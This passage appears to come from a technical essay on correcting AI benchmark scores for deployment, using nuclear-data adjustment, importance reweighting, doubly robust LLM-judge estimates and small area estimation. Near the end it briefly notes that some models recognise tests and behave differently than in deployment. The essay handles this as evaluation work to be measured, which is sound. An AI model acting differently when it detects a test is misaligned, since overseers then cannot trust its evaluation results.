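| Errors in nuclear data | Shared error sources | Unclear instructions; tools that differ from the test |
| Covariance matrix C | Prior uncertainty of the error sources | Standard deviation of 10 points each, independent |
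| Experimental error V | Uncertainty of a measured bias | Standard error of 3 points |

The word "benchmark" can cause confusion here because a nuclear benchmark is a laboratory experiment that provides the true value, while an AI benchmark provides the prediction and the true value comes from deployment.

The size of an error source is the bias, in percentage points, that it causes in a domain with a sensitivity of 1. For example, unclear instructions with a size of 8 cause 8 points of bias in that domain and 16 points in a domain with a sensitivity of 2. Before looking at the measured biases, the developer assumes a prior in which each source's size has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 points.

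| Domain | Sensitivity to unclear instructions | Sensitivity to different tools | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 1 | 0.5 | 12 points |
| Customer support | 0.5 | 1 | 9 points |
| Legal drafting | 2 | 1 | unknown |

In both measured domains, the agent did worse in use than the benchmarks predicted. Legal drafting is highly sensitive, perhaps because a contract can fail completely if the client leaves out one important fact.

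### Similarity weighting: a bias of 11.3 points

Uncertainty propagation comes first. Each error source has a variance of 10² = 100. Because the sources are independent, the prior variance of a domain's bias is the sum of its squared sensitivities times 100:

- legal drafting: (2² + 1²) × 100 = 500, a standard deviation of 22.4 points
- software repair: (1² + 0.5²) × 100 = 125, a standard deviation of 11.2 points
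- customer support: (0.5² + 1²) × 100 = 125, also 11.2 points

Legal drafting has a covariance of (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) × 100 = 250 with software repair and (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) × 100 = 200 with customer support. The product of the standard deviations is √(500 × 125) = 250 for both pairs. Dividing each covariance by this product gives legal drafting a similarity of 1.0 to software repair and 0.8 to customer support.

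With Whisper's weighting formula and a cutoff of 0.7, software repair gets a weight of 1 and customer support gets (0.8 − 0.7) / (1.0 − 0.7) = 0.33. Whisper would go on to build a distribution of worst cases. A simple weighted mean gives

(1 × 12 + 0.33 × 9) / 1.33 = 11.3 points

and a corrected success rate of about 69%.

Under the same sensitivities and prior, this mean will typically miss the true bias of legal drafting by 12.1 points, mostly because the two domains being averaged are both less sensitive than legal drafting. If the developer considered only the standard errors of the two measurements, they would put the uncertainty at 2.4 points.

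### Least squares: a bias of 22.4 points

Least squares also multiplies each measured bias by a weight, but the weights need not add up to 1. They depend on how much variance each measured domain shares with legal drafting, how much the two measured domains share with each other, and how precise the measurements are. Software repair and customer support share (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) × 100 = 100. The measured bias of each has a total variance of 125 + 3² = 134. If u is the weight for software repair and v the weight for customer support, then

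134u + 100v = 250

100u + 134v = 200

The solution is u = 1.697 and v = 0.226. The estimated bias is 1.697 × 12 + 0.226 × 9 = 22.4 points, which happens to equal the prior standard deviation. The corrected success rate is about 58%.

The measurements reduce the variance from 500 to 500 − 1.697 × 250 − 0.226 × 200 = 30.5, which gives a standard deviation of 5.5 points. A 95% interval for the success rate is 47% to 68%.

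The revised error sources, 8.94 points for unclear instructions and 4.52 for different tools, give the same result. The estimated bias for legal drafting is 2 × 8.94 + 4.52 = 22.4. For software repair it is 8.94 + 0.5 × 4.52 = 11.2, slightly less than the measured 12, and the calculation treats the difference as measurement error. Sources of 10 and 4 would match both measured biases exactly and give legal drafting a bias of 24. The prior slightly lowers the estimate because it makes smaller errors more likely.

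The two methods differ mainly because of the flaw that the Oak Ridge critique found in the similarity index, which scores legal drafting as a perfect match for software repair even though each source has twice the effect there. The critique's scaling doubles both measured biases here and brings the weighted mean to 22.5 points.

This simple correction is not always enough. Williams and colleagues recommend least squares where few or no experiments resemble the application, because separate experiments can each validate part of it. Suppose one domain has a bias of 8 points entirely from unclear instructions, and another has a bias of 5 points entirely from different tools. A third domain has a sensitivity of 1 to both sources, so its bias should be near 13 points. But its similarity to each measured domain is only 0.71. A cutoff of 0.8 would exclude both, and averaging their biases would give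 6.5 points. Least squares gives 11.9 points with the prior and standard errors used above.

A held-out test on the two measured domains would not show which method is better for legal drafting. With one domain hidden, similarity weighting predicts that its bias equals the other's, and is wrong by 3 points each time. Least squares predicts customer support almost perfectly but gives 6.7 points for software repair, an error of 5.3. The test therefore slightly favours similarity weighting. But software repair and customer support are equally sensitive overall, so neither method is tested on a more sensitive domain. Williams and colleagues suggest hiding an experiment similar to the application and checking that its predicted bias is close to the application's. That check also makes sense only if the experiment and the application are about equally sensitive overall.

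### Residual bias

So far, the calculation has assumed that the two error sources explain everything except measurement error. *Generalized Bayesian Framework for Evaluation of Integral Benchmark Experiments* (Brown, Arbanas and colleagues) calls the corresponding assumption in nuclear engineering "perfection". Conventional least squares adjusts the nuclear data and the measurements until they agree exactly. The paper's alternative lets evaluators specify in advance how much disagreement should remain.

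ASNR's *Theory*, a methods page from the French nuclear safety authority, also lists the assumption that nuclear data dominate the bias. The developer cannot defend the similar assumption that unclear instructions and different tools dominate the AI system's bias the way Perfetti and colleagues defend the nuclear one. For example, software repair may have a problem with outdated code libraries, which neither unclear instructions nor different tools would account for.

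Suppose that every domain therefore has a residual bias with a standard deviation of 5 points, independent of the others. This adds 25 to the variance of each domain but nothing to the variances they share:

159u + 100v = 250

100u + 159v = 200

The weights become 1.292 and 0.445. The estimated bias falls to 19.5 points because the calculation now attributes part of the measured 12 and 9 points to local problems, which don't carry over to legal drafting. The variance is 525 − 1.292 × 250 − 0.445 × 200 = 113, so the standard deviation rises from 5.5 to 10.6 points.

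Legal drafting's own residual explains only part of the increase. It adds 25 to the old variance of 30.5, which would raise the standard deviation to 7.5 points. The rest comes from the residuals in the measured domains, because the developer can no longer tell how much of a measured bias the shared sources caused. Legal drafting is very sensitive to those sources, so its estimate magnifies any mistake about them. If software repair has a residual of 5 points, the estimate for legal drafting is too high by 1.292 × 5, or about 6.5 points.

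The 95% interval for the success rate now runs from 40% to 81%, which includes the original prediction of 80%. Measuring the two known biases more precisely would hardly help, since the standard deviation would still be 9.7 points even if their standard errors were zero. Adding more domains would help more. With five like software repair and five like customer support, the standard deviation would fall to 7.0 points. It can never fall below 5 without data from legal drafting itself.

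The results depend on the assumed 5 points, and two measured domains are too few to estimate that figure well. The residuals may also be correlated. If the same lenient reviewers judged success in both domains, the two measurements share some of their error. Brown and colleagues warn that leaving out such covariances makes the calculated uncertainty unreasonably small.

### Where the sensitivities could come from

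SCALE computes nuclear sensitivities from the equations of neutron transport. The developer has no such equations for the agent, so it would have to get the figures 2 and 1 for legal drafting another way.

The most direct way to estimate the bias is to vary the test conditions. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared agents' performance on the same tasks in a full simulated company and in smaller environments that experts built for each task. The agents met 68.0% of the success criteria in the full company and 76.7% in the smaller environments, a difference of 8.7 points (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). In the full company, 175 attempts at a criterion failed because the agent never reached the necessary evidence, compared with 63 in the smaller environments. If real workplaces are like the full company, a test in the smaller environments would overestimate success by about 8.7 points.

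Sensitivities can differ widely between tasks. Seven of the eight tasks had higher pass rates in the smaller environments, but one had a pass rate 13.0 points lower. If a sensitivity of 1 means an effect of 8.7 points, that task has a sensitivity of about −1.5. Switching from one expert's environment to another's for the same task also changed the pass rate, by 6.6 points on average.

The developer could similarly study unclear instructions by rewriting tasks in the vaguer language of real clients. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) found that models' sensitivity to perturbations systematically inflates or deflates benchmark estimates. With a few dozen legal tasks, the developer could measure this effect before the law firm uses the agent, though the results might apply only to the tested combination of model and software. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover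 scientific findings, ran a stronger and a weaker model in the same agent software. The stronger model did not consistently beat the weaker one, and it exceeded the time limit on three of five tasks. A version of the stronger model finished those three tasks in time in different agent software. Five tasks are few, but the result suggests that sensitivity to tools depends on the whole system.

Evaluators could also ask experts. Lawyers who have read some of the agent's drafts might judge that legal drafting has a sensitivity of between 1 and 3 to unclear instructions. *Roll-up of Validation Results to a Target Application* (Hills, 2013), a Sandia National Laboratories report, shows how to use such a judgement. Evaluators turn the expert's range into a probability distribution, draw values from it and repeat the calculation for each. In the version without residual bias, a sensitivity of 1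 gives legal drafting a bias of 13.5 points, and a sensitivity of 3 gives 31.3. The expert's uncertainty therefore matters more than the 5.5 points from the least-squares formula.

Existing annotations of AI tasks mostly describe difficulty, which is different from bias. If an agent fails at a hard task equally often in the test and in deployment, the bias is zero. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses ADeLe, a system that annotates questions with the level of each ability they demand. Its evaluations are text-only and exclude external tools, so they could not show how sensitive a domain is to different tools. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicts difficulty from task descriptions, using results for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks.

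Patterns in past scores are a third possible source of sensitivities. Factor analysis estimates a few hidden variables that could explain why some results rise and fall together, and its loadings measure how strongly each result depends on each variable. Loadings calculated from the biases of many systems in many domains could serve as sensitivities. Legal drafting has no measured biases, so it would have no loadings. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Discovery* contrasts the common-cause explanation with network models, which explain correlations by direct links between the items. If the network explanation is right, there may be no shared error source to adjust.

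### Where the analogy fails

In nuclear engineering, the list of error sources comes from physics. In the AI example, the developer chose "unclear instructions" and "different tools" because they seemed plausible, and someone else might choose other sources. In a simulated transport problem, Hills left an important cause out of both the model and the experiments, and the projected result had no relation to the true behaviour. He writes that his method, like any other, "cannot create knowledge out of nothing". Suppose the AI agent often cites repealed statutes, which lowers its success in legal drafting by 15 points. Neither measured domain involves statutes, so both bias estimates would stay the same.

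He also tested the less severe case where the model lacks a cause that does affect the experiments. Adjusting the model's other parameters to fit the measurements improved its predictions of the same quantity under new conditions, but its predictions of a different quantity were still far off. Similarly, error sources fitted to success rates might give a tolerable estimate for legal drafting but fail to predict how much time lawyers spend correcting the drafts.

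The covariances are also guesses, though nuclear engineering has the same problem to a lesser degree. Williams and colleagues describe the available covariance data as quite limited, and SCALE fills gaps with approximations. In the version without residual bias, the prior has only a moderate effect. Halving its standard deviation to 5 points gives a bias of 19.3 instead of 22.4, and doubling it to 20 gives 23.5. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two sources gives 22.2. Reducing legal drafting's sensitivity to unclear instructions from 2 to 1.5 changes the bias more than any of these, to 17.9.

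A larger set of measured domains would make it easier to detect bad guesses. TSURFER calculates chi-square, which compares the observed disagreements with those expected from the stated uncertainties. Williams and colleagues suggest that chi-square per degree of freedom, here per measured domain, should be within about 20% of 1. If it is higher, the uncertainties may be too small, and if it is lower, they may be too large. The developer gets 0.54, but this means very little because, with only two domains, the value would fall within 20% of 1 only about 15% of the time even if every assumption were correct.

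The calculation also allows success rates below 0% or above 100%. Before the developer uses the measured biases, the prior gives legal drafting a 19% chance of a bias below −20 points, which would mean a success rate above 100%. One remedy is to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which have no upper or lower limit. Suppose the 12-point bias in software repair was a drop from a predicted 80% to 68%. In a domain with a predicted rate of 20%, a drop twice as large would give a success rate of −4% if measured in percentage points, but 7% if measured in log-odds.

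With log-odds, an error source no longer has a linear effect in percentage points. Nuclear engineers face a related problem in some applications. *Nuclear Data Adjustment for Nonlinear Applications in the OECD/NEA WPNCS SG14 Benchmark* (2025) describes an international exercise to test adjustment methods on nonlinear applications and on experiments that have little in common with the application. Brown and colleagues propose random sampling instead of the least-squares formula in such cases because the adjusted values no longer follow a normal distribution. The developer could easily sample the two error sources, but would also have to guess the formula for the nonlinear effect that sampling requires.

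An AI agent may change every few weeks, unlike a cross-section, which stays the same when a laboratory updates its software. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a task's success probability relative to a particular agent and grader, so a new version of either can change it. Suppose an update teaches the agent to ask about missing facts, which halves the effect of unclear instructions. The biases of 12 and 9 points would then apply only to the old version, and if the developer kept using them, the estimate for legal drafting would be about 9 points too high.

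Some models can also distinguish a test from deployment and behave differently. The measured biases for software repair and customer support already include this effect, because they compare behaviour in the two settings. But the effect may be larger in legal drafting, for instance because artificial contracts are easy to recognise. The developer could add "recognises the test" as a third error source, but would then need its sensitivity in all three domains and would have to estimate three sources from two measured biases.

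### Widening the uncertainty with distance

Least squares can give a very small uncertainty for a long extrapolation. Without residual bias, reducing the standard errors of the two measured biases from 3 to 0.3 points would cut the standard deviation for legal drafting from 5.5 to 0.6. The developer's estimate would then be precise, but it would still depend on a guess that legal drafting is twice as sensitive.

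*Real-Space Model Validation and Predictor-Corrector Extrapolation* (Romero, 2018) uses the distance of the extrapolation to set the uncertainty. Its test problem, from Sandia, concerns metal beams that bend under a load. Engineers calibrated a model at 20°C, compared it with two beams at 60°C and wanted to predict a cautious upper limit on how far nearly all beams would bend at 80°C. At 60°C, the model gave a limit of 0.362 metres but the two beams implied 0.701 metres, because the model did not account for the material softening in the heat.

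Romero reduced the stiffness in the model until its limit was 0.707. For 80°C, he made the reduction 1.5 times as large, because 80°C is 60 degrees above the calibration temperature instead of 40, and obtained a limit of 1.278. Keeping the original reduction would have left the limit at 0.707. He used the difference of 0.571 as the uncertainty in both directions, which gave a range from 0.707 to 1.849. The range contained the true value of about 0.8, but the central estimate was about 60% too high. Some of that excess was deliberate caution, because he was extrapolating an upper confidence limit from only two beams.

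For legal drafting, the scaled correction is 22.4 points, and the unscaled correction is the least-squares estimate for software repair, 11.2 points. Romero's rule gives a bias between 11.2 and 33.6 points, or a success rate between 46% and 69%. This range nearly matches the 95% interval from least squares without residual bias, but only by coincidence. If the standard errors fell to 0.3 points, the least-squares interval would shrink to little more than a point on either side, while Romero's range would remain about 24 points wide. If legal drafting were three times as sensitive as software repair, his range would extend from 11.2 to 56.0 points.

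Romero's range has no stated probability of containing the truth, and he calls its upper half "somewhat arbitrary". But a formal probability may be of little use this far from the data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on a toy regression problem. All of them produced intervals with nearly the intended coverage within the range of the training data. None was fully reliable outside that range, because modelling assumptions largely determined the predictions there.

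The rule also requires a measure of distance. Temperature works for the beams, but there is no natural scale from software repair to legal drafting. The ratio of their sensitivities can serve instead, but then underestimating legal drafting's sensitivity makes both the correction and the range around it too small.

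## Reweighting a labelled test to match deployment inputs

In the legal-drafting example, the developer had to guess how sensitive the new domain is to each error source. Evaluators can instead calculate the effect of one error source, a difference in the mix of inputs, as the bank could with its short and long requests. They need a labelled test, which is a set of items with known correct answers, and a sample of deployment inputs, which they don't have to grade.

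### Importance weights

Suppose evaluators sort inputs into types. Let p_test(x) be the share of type x in the test, p_dep(x) its share in deployment, and a(x) the system's accuracy on it. The test score is the sum of p_test(x) · a(x) over all types. Deployment accuracy is the sum of p_dep(x) · a(x), which equals

Σ p_test(x) · w(x) · a(x), with w(x) = p_dep(x) / p_test(x)

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. If a type is twice as common in deployment as in the test, each test item of that type counts twice. The formula uses the same a(x) on both sides, so it assumes that accuracy within a type is the same in the test and in deployment.

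Take an invented test of 1,000 items:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 800 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Share of deployment | 30% | 70% |
| Importance weight | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 |

The test score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. Deployment accuracy is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62%, so the unadjusted score has a bias of +20 points.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 200 hard items now determine 70% of it. If all results have the same variance σ², their weighted mean has a variance of σ² · Σw² / (Σw)², where the sums run over the test items. A plain average of m results has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

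m = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5² = 2,562.5, so m is 1,000² / 2,562.5, or about 390. The standard error rises from 1.2 points to 2.5. Adding 500 more easy items would leave the standard error at 2.5, but adding 500 more hard ones would reduce it to 1.4.

The deployment shares are uncertain too. Because the two accuracies differ by 40 points, a one-point error in the share of hard inputs changes the estimate by 0.4 points. With a random sample of 400 deployment inputs, the share has a standard error of 2.3 points, which alone gives the accuracy estimate a standard error of 0.9 points. Combining 2.5 and 0.9 gives a total standard error of 2.7 points.

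These figures are correct only if the system's accuracy on each type of input is the same in deployment as on the test. If the system gets only 40% of the hard deployment inputs right, true accuracy is 55%, and the reweighted prediction is still 7 points too high.

### A type that the test lacks

Now suppose 10% of deployment inputs belong to a type absent from the test, and the other 90% keep the 30:70 mix. The missing type has p_test(x) = 0, so its importance weight is undefined. The known types contribute 0.9 × 62 = 55.8 percentage points to deployment accuracy. The missing type adds nothing if the system always fails on it and 10 points if it always succeeds, so deployment accuracy lies between 55.8% and 65.8%.

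More items of the old types would make the two bounds more precise but would not bring them closer together. Assuming that the missing type is no harder than the hard items and no easier than the easy ones would narrow the range to between 60.8% and 64.8%, but the test contains no evidence for that assumption. Grading 100 inputs of the missing type is safer than assuming this and takes fairly little work. If the system gets 40 of them right, the estimate becomes 59.8%, and the uncertainty about the new type contributes only half a point to the standard error.

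### Choosing the types: Mandoline

Real inputs are not sorted into types, and almost every written request is unique, so evaluators cannot count how often each one occurs in the test and in deployment. They can instead train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs and convert its probabilities into weights, but the classifier may pick up irrelevant differences. If all test items carry a 2025 date and all deployment inputs a 2026 date, the classifier can separate them perfectly by date. The two sets then have no overlap, so reweighting cannot make the test match deployment, even if dates have no effect on accuracy.

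Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *MANDOLINE*, let users choose the relevant differences. Their method has four steps:

1. Users write slicing functions, which are yes-or-no rules such as "contains the word *not*". Existing metadata can also serve as slices.
2. A program applies the rules to the labelled test and the unlabelled deployment sample, so that a short row of yes-or-no answers represents each input.
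3. With half of the labelled items, it estimates the density ratio, which is the importance weight for each combination of answers. It looks for weights that bring the reweighted test as close as possible to the deployment sample. Users who know how often a rule is wrong can enter its error rates, and the program corrects for them.
4. It applies the weights to the other half of the labelled items and averages the results.

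Chen and colleagues divide the error of the estimate into bias and variance. Bias comes from relevant differences that no slice captures and from wrong error rates for the rules. Variance comes from estimating the weights and the accuracy on limited data, and it grows with the largest weight. Adding slices can reduce the bias, but it tends to increase the variance by producing rarer combinations with larger weights.

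With complete and accurate slices, the method estimated accuracy closely. In one test, image classifiers labelled faces as male or female, and 1% of the labelled photographs were blurry, compared with 30% of the target photographs. One classifier was right on 97.5% of sharp photographs and 91% of blurry ones, so its accuracy fell from 97.4% on the labelled set to 95.6% on the target set. Using blurriness as the only slice, Chen and colleagues estimated target accuracy with an average error of 0.16 points, compared with 1.74 points for the unadjusted score and 0.53 points using weights from a classifier.

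Noisy slices added little error for a model that detects toxic comments, where the mix of comments mentioning groups such as women or men differed between the two datasets. Slicing with simple keyword rules gave an error of 0.10 points, about the same as slicing with human annotations of the groups (which the paper reports as 0.12 in one place and 0.16 in another). Classifier weights gave a lower error here, 0.03, so handwritten slices are not always the best choice.

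Incomplete slices were a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the target data, the second sentence always reused words from the first, and it failed to follow in half of the cases. In the main source dataset, it failed to follow in only 1.7% of the cases with such overlap. Slicing by word overlap alone left an average error of 16.9 points, because the overlapping cases still differed between the datasets. Adding slices for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the predictions of a classifier trained to recognise the target data reduced it to 0.6.

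That success depended on first moving 1% of the target data, with labels, into the source dataset. Chen and colleagues also knew the true accuracy, so they could see the error shrink with each new slice. Evaluators cannot check this in a domain without a matching benchmark. The experiments used image and text classifiers, so they do not show that a few slices would be enough for an agent that uses tools on long tasks.

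### Testing for a drop in accuracy without deployment labels

Sometimes a customer only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) test for this using the model's own confidence. They fit a logistic regression on labelled data from the original domain to predict whether each answer is correct. Its inputs are twelve signals from the model's output, such as the highest class probability and the gap between the two most likely classes. They then compare the average predicted correctness on the test data with that on the deployment data.

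The comparison is a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the model is worse in deployment by more than the margin. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data contradict that assumption strongly enough, and "inconclusive" otherwise. An inconclusive result can mean that the model is unsuitable or that the sample is too small.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments with classifiers that identify land use in satellite images, with the margin set to zero and the significance level to 5%. In about 8,400 runs, accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the deployment data than on the test data, and the filter never returned "suitable". It wrongly returned "suitable" in some runs with smaller drops. When deployment accuracy was more than 3 points higher, it returned "suitable" in over 80% of runs. These runs are far from independent because they combine only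 46 deployment samples and three trained models with different subsets of the test data.

The filter needs the predicted probabilities to be correct on average in deployment as well as in the test. A model that becomes overconfident on unfamiliar inputs violates this condition, and Pouget and colleagues state that there is then no guarantee on the rate of false approvals. They suggest grading a small deployment sample and correcting the margin:

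corrected margin = margin + (overestimate of accuracy in the test) − (overestimate in deployment)

Suppose the regression predicts 88% accuracy in the test and 85% in deployment, while the true figures are 86% and 78%. With a margin of 5 points, the predicted drop of 3 looks acceptable, although accuracy has fallen by 8. The regression overestimates accuracy by 2 points in the test and 7 in deployment, so the corrected margin is 5 + 2 − 7 = 0, and the predicted drop of 3 now fails. The satellite experiments did not use this correction, so their results show that the original probabilities were good enough for those images. Other evaluators cannot assume the same for their own data.

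The method also assumes that customers supply representative data, and it covers only average accuracy in classification tasks. A contract written by a language model has no class probabilities, so evaluators would need other signals of correctness.

### Doubly robust evaluation with LLM judges

Human raters often score open-ended answers, but the available raters may differ from the people who will use the system, and some stop before they finish. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, can rate everything but may disagree with people. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) combine human and LLM ratings. They prompt the judge to rate answers as a person with given characteristics, such as age and education, would, and use these "persona ratings" to help predict human ratings.

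Let Y be a human rating, μ the model's prediction of it, and α the importance weight divided by the probability that the rater completes the rating. (For missing ratings, α is zero.) The estimate is

(average of μ over deployment) + (average of α · (Y − μ) over the test)

The first term is the average predicted rating over the deployment inputs, and the second corrects it using the weighted prediction errors on the test. In the example with easy and hard items, suppose the model predicts success rates of 85% on easy items and 70% on hard ones, when the actual rates are 90% and 50%. Its average prediction over deployment is 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 70 = 74.5%. The errors, actual minus predicted, are +5 and −20 points, so the correction is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 20 = −12.5 points, and the estimate is exactly 62%.

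If the predictions are right instead, the errors average zero within each type, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because either good predictions or good weights are enough. If both are wrong, some error remains. Suppose the weights correspond to an even mix of easy and hard inputs in deployment. The correction becomes 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −7.5, and the estimate is 67%, which is 5 points too high. Reweighting alone would give 70%, and the predictions alone would give 74.5%.

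Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and two semi-synthetic datasets. The PRISM dataset contained 1,000 real conversations, but GPT-5 generated the ratings that stood in for human judgments of helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 100. DICES had real human ratings of harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4. In both datasets, the source and target conversations were of different kinds, and the researchers varied the mix of raters and the number of missing ratings. They mostly simulated the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the ratings they treated as true. The table gives the average error and the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true mean.

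| Method | PRISM error | PRISM coverage | DICES error | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of human ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Combined ratings, no correction for sampling | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, two weight models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, one weight model | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

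Reweighting alone did worse than no adjustment on both datasets. One possible reason is that the formula divides by the number of test items instead of the sum of the weights. If the estimated weights averaged 0.75 when they should average 1, every result would be about a quarter too low. Chen and colleagues avoid this by scaling their weights to a fixed total. The last two rows differ in how they estimate α. Dividing one model's output by another's magnifies their errors, so the better version learns the ratio directly.

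Even that version fell short of 95% coverage on DICES. The intervals were reliable on both datasets when the persona ratings correlated at 0.65 or higher with the human ratings, but GPT-5's actual persona ratings on DICES reached only 0.43. The method also needs overlap between source and target, and it assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics rate the same content alike in both. Double robustness does not protect the estimate if a hospital's patients judge an answer by standards that the recorded characteristics do not capture.

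### Deployment-weighted benchmark scores

Many benchmarks cover several subjects or tasks and report a plain average. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, proposes also publishing a deployment-weighted score, an average that weights each domain's score by its share of actual use. Developers would publish these scores for a few typical settings, such as consumer chat, office work and coding. They would also report how much scores vary between domains, and keep tests of rare but serious failures separate from the average.

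The weighting can change which system scores best. Suppose a competitor gets 84% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones right. It scores 79.2% on the original test, below the first system's 82%. In the deployment with mostly hard inputs, it scores 67.2%, above the first system's 62%. If developers publish the score for each type of item, buyers can make this calculation with their own mix of inputs.

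Gans suggests taking the weights from usage logs, product telemetry or other data on how often people send each kind of prompt. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, evaluators would need the score in each subject and its share of use. For HELM, which covers many scenarios and several measures of quality, he would also account for how serious errors are in each scenario. Weighting by seriousness changes what the score predicts, so evaluators would have to compare it with a deployment outcome weighted the same way. A difference between the weighted score and the plain success rate is not an evaluation bias.

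Some published weights are not based on usage data. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives 70% of the weight to two mathematics benchmarks, 20% to science questions and 10% to a test of truthfulness. It calls the result illustrative and also tries other weights, which is sensible because few deployments consist mostly of mathematics problems.

Gans also argues that plain averages tend to overstate how reliable systems are. He compares a system's knowledge to a bridge with a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way on the long one, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark that counts every domain once gives too little weight to large domains that the system knows poorly. In his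 model, when knowledge is randomly scattered, the expected squared error for users is twice what such a benchmark implies.

This theoretical result depends on larger domains having higher error rates. The opposite is also plausible, because developers have good reason to train their systems on the most common requests. A plain average would then underestimate the success rate in use. Evaluators therefore need each domain's actual share of use rather than a standard discount.

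Usage logs also underrepresent the requests a system handles badly, because people learn not to use it for them. Suppose 70% of a company's requests are hard, but employees handle most of those themselves, so only 30% of the requests in the assistant's log are hard. Weighting accuracies of 90% on easy requests and 50% on hard ones by their shares of the log gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78%, which correctly describes current use. If managers then make the assistant compulsory for all requests, accuracy falls to 62%. To predict that, they would need to sample from all the requests employees receive, including those that never reach the assistant.

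## Task types and user groups with few or no labels

Reweighting requires the system's accuracy on each type of input, but for some task types and user groups, evaluators have few or no graded cases. Statistical offices have the same problem with surveys. A national income survey may reach only a dozen people in a small town, too few for a useful average. Small area estimation deals with this by combining a small group's own data with information from other groups. Its standard tool is the Fay–Herriot model, proposed in 1979 to estimate income per head in small places with the help of housing data and tax records (*Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation*, 2025).

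### Averaging a domain's own estimate with a regression

The model treats a domain's own estimate, calculated only from its labels, as the true success rate plus a sampling error with variance d. It treats the true rate as the prediction of a regression plus a domain effect with variance σ². The regression is a formula, fitted across domains, that predicts the success rate from recorded features such as the benchmark score or the average length of requests. The domain effect is whatever those features don't explain. The best estimate is then

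γ × (own estimate) + (1 − γ) × (regression), with γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Suppose the bank's assistant resolved 39 of 52 graded requests about mortgages. The estimate from these requests alone is 75%, with a standard error of 6 points, so its variance d is 36. The regression predicts 60% for a domain with these features, and true rates scatter around the regression with a standard deviation of 8 points, so σ² is 64. The weight γ is 64/(64 + 36) = 0.64, and the combined estimate is 0.64 × 75 + 0.36 × 60 = 69.6%. Its variance is γ × d = 23.04, which reduces the standard deviation from 6 points to 4.8.

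If nobody has graded any mortgage requests, the domain has no estimate of its own and the regression gets all the weight. The estimate is 60% with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the 95% interval is ±15.7 points. This interval is too narrow because the bank also has to estimate the regression's coefficients and σ. If the regression's prediction has a standard error of 3 points, the interval grows to ±16.7 points.

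If the bank's benchmarks predict 80% for mortgage requests, the uncovered domain, the estimated evaluation bias is 80 − 60 = +20 points, give or take at least 15.7. The domain effect corresponds to the residual bias in the legal-drafting example. The regression estimates its coefficients from the measured domains, so nobody has to guess sensitivities. However, it needs a good number of measured domains, and two are not enough.

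Even a few labels help. Grading 20 mortgage requests would reduce the ±15.7 to about ±12.7.

The model treats sampling errors as normally distributed, which is least accurate for the smallest domains. Statisticians have nevertheless used it successfully for yes-or-no outcomes, according to *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026). A more serious problem is that it pulls the estimates for all domains with the same d towards the regression by the same fraction. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the model cannot distinguish a truly unusual domain from one with noisy data. If the assistant's true success rate on mortgages were 85%, the combined estimate would average 76%, 9 points too low. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, note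 that this pull, called shrinkage, lowers the average error over many tasks but may invalidate the interval for any single one. Shrinkage is therefore a poor choice if the unusual domain is the one people are worried about.

### Prediction-powered smoothing

Evaluators usually have other data besides labels, such as an LLM judge's scores for every conversation. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) treats these scores as predictions of the labels and corrects the average prediction by the average error on the labelled cases. It works like the doubly robust estimator, but without the importance weights.

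Suppose the judge passes 70% of all mortgage conversations. Among the 50 that people also graded, the judge passes 74% and people pass 66%. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on those 50, so PPI subtracts 8 points from 70% and estimates 62%. The human grades alone would give 66%, but the graded conversations seem to have been easier than the rest, since the judge passes more of them than it does overall.

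With a poor judge, this correction adds more noise than it removes. The generalized regression estimator (GREG) therefore applies only a fraction λ of it, which makes the estimate here 66 − 4λ. GREG estimates λ from how well the judge's predictions track the labels, so λ is near zero for a useless judge.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, by Kawano, Li and Parker, combines the two ideas. Prediction-powered smoothing fits a Fay–Herriot model that uses the GREG estimate as each domain's own estimate and the domain's average prediction as a feature in the regression. An extended version adds a taxonomy, so that the estimate for a task type draws more on other task types in the same benchmark.

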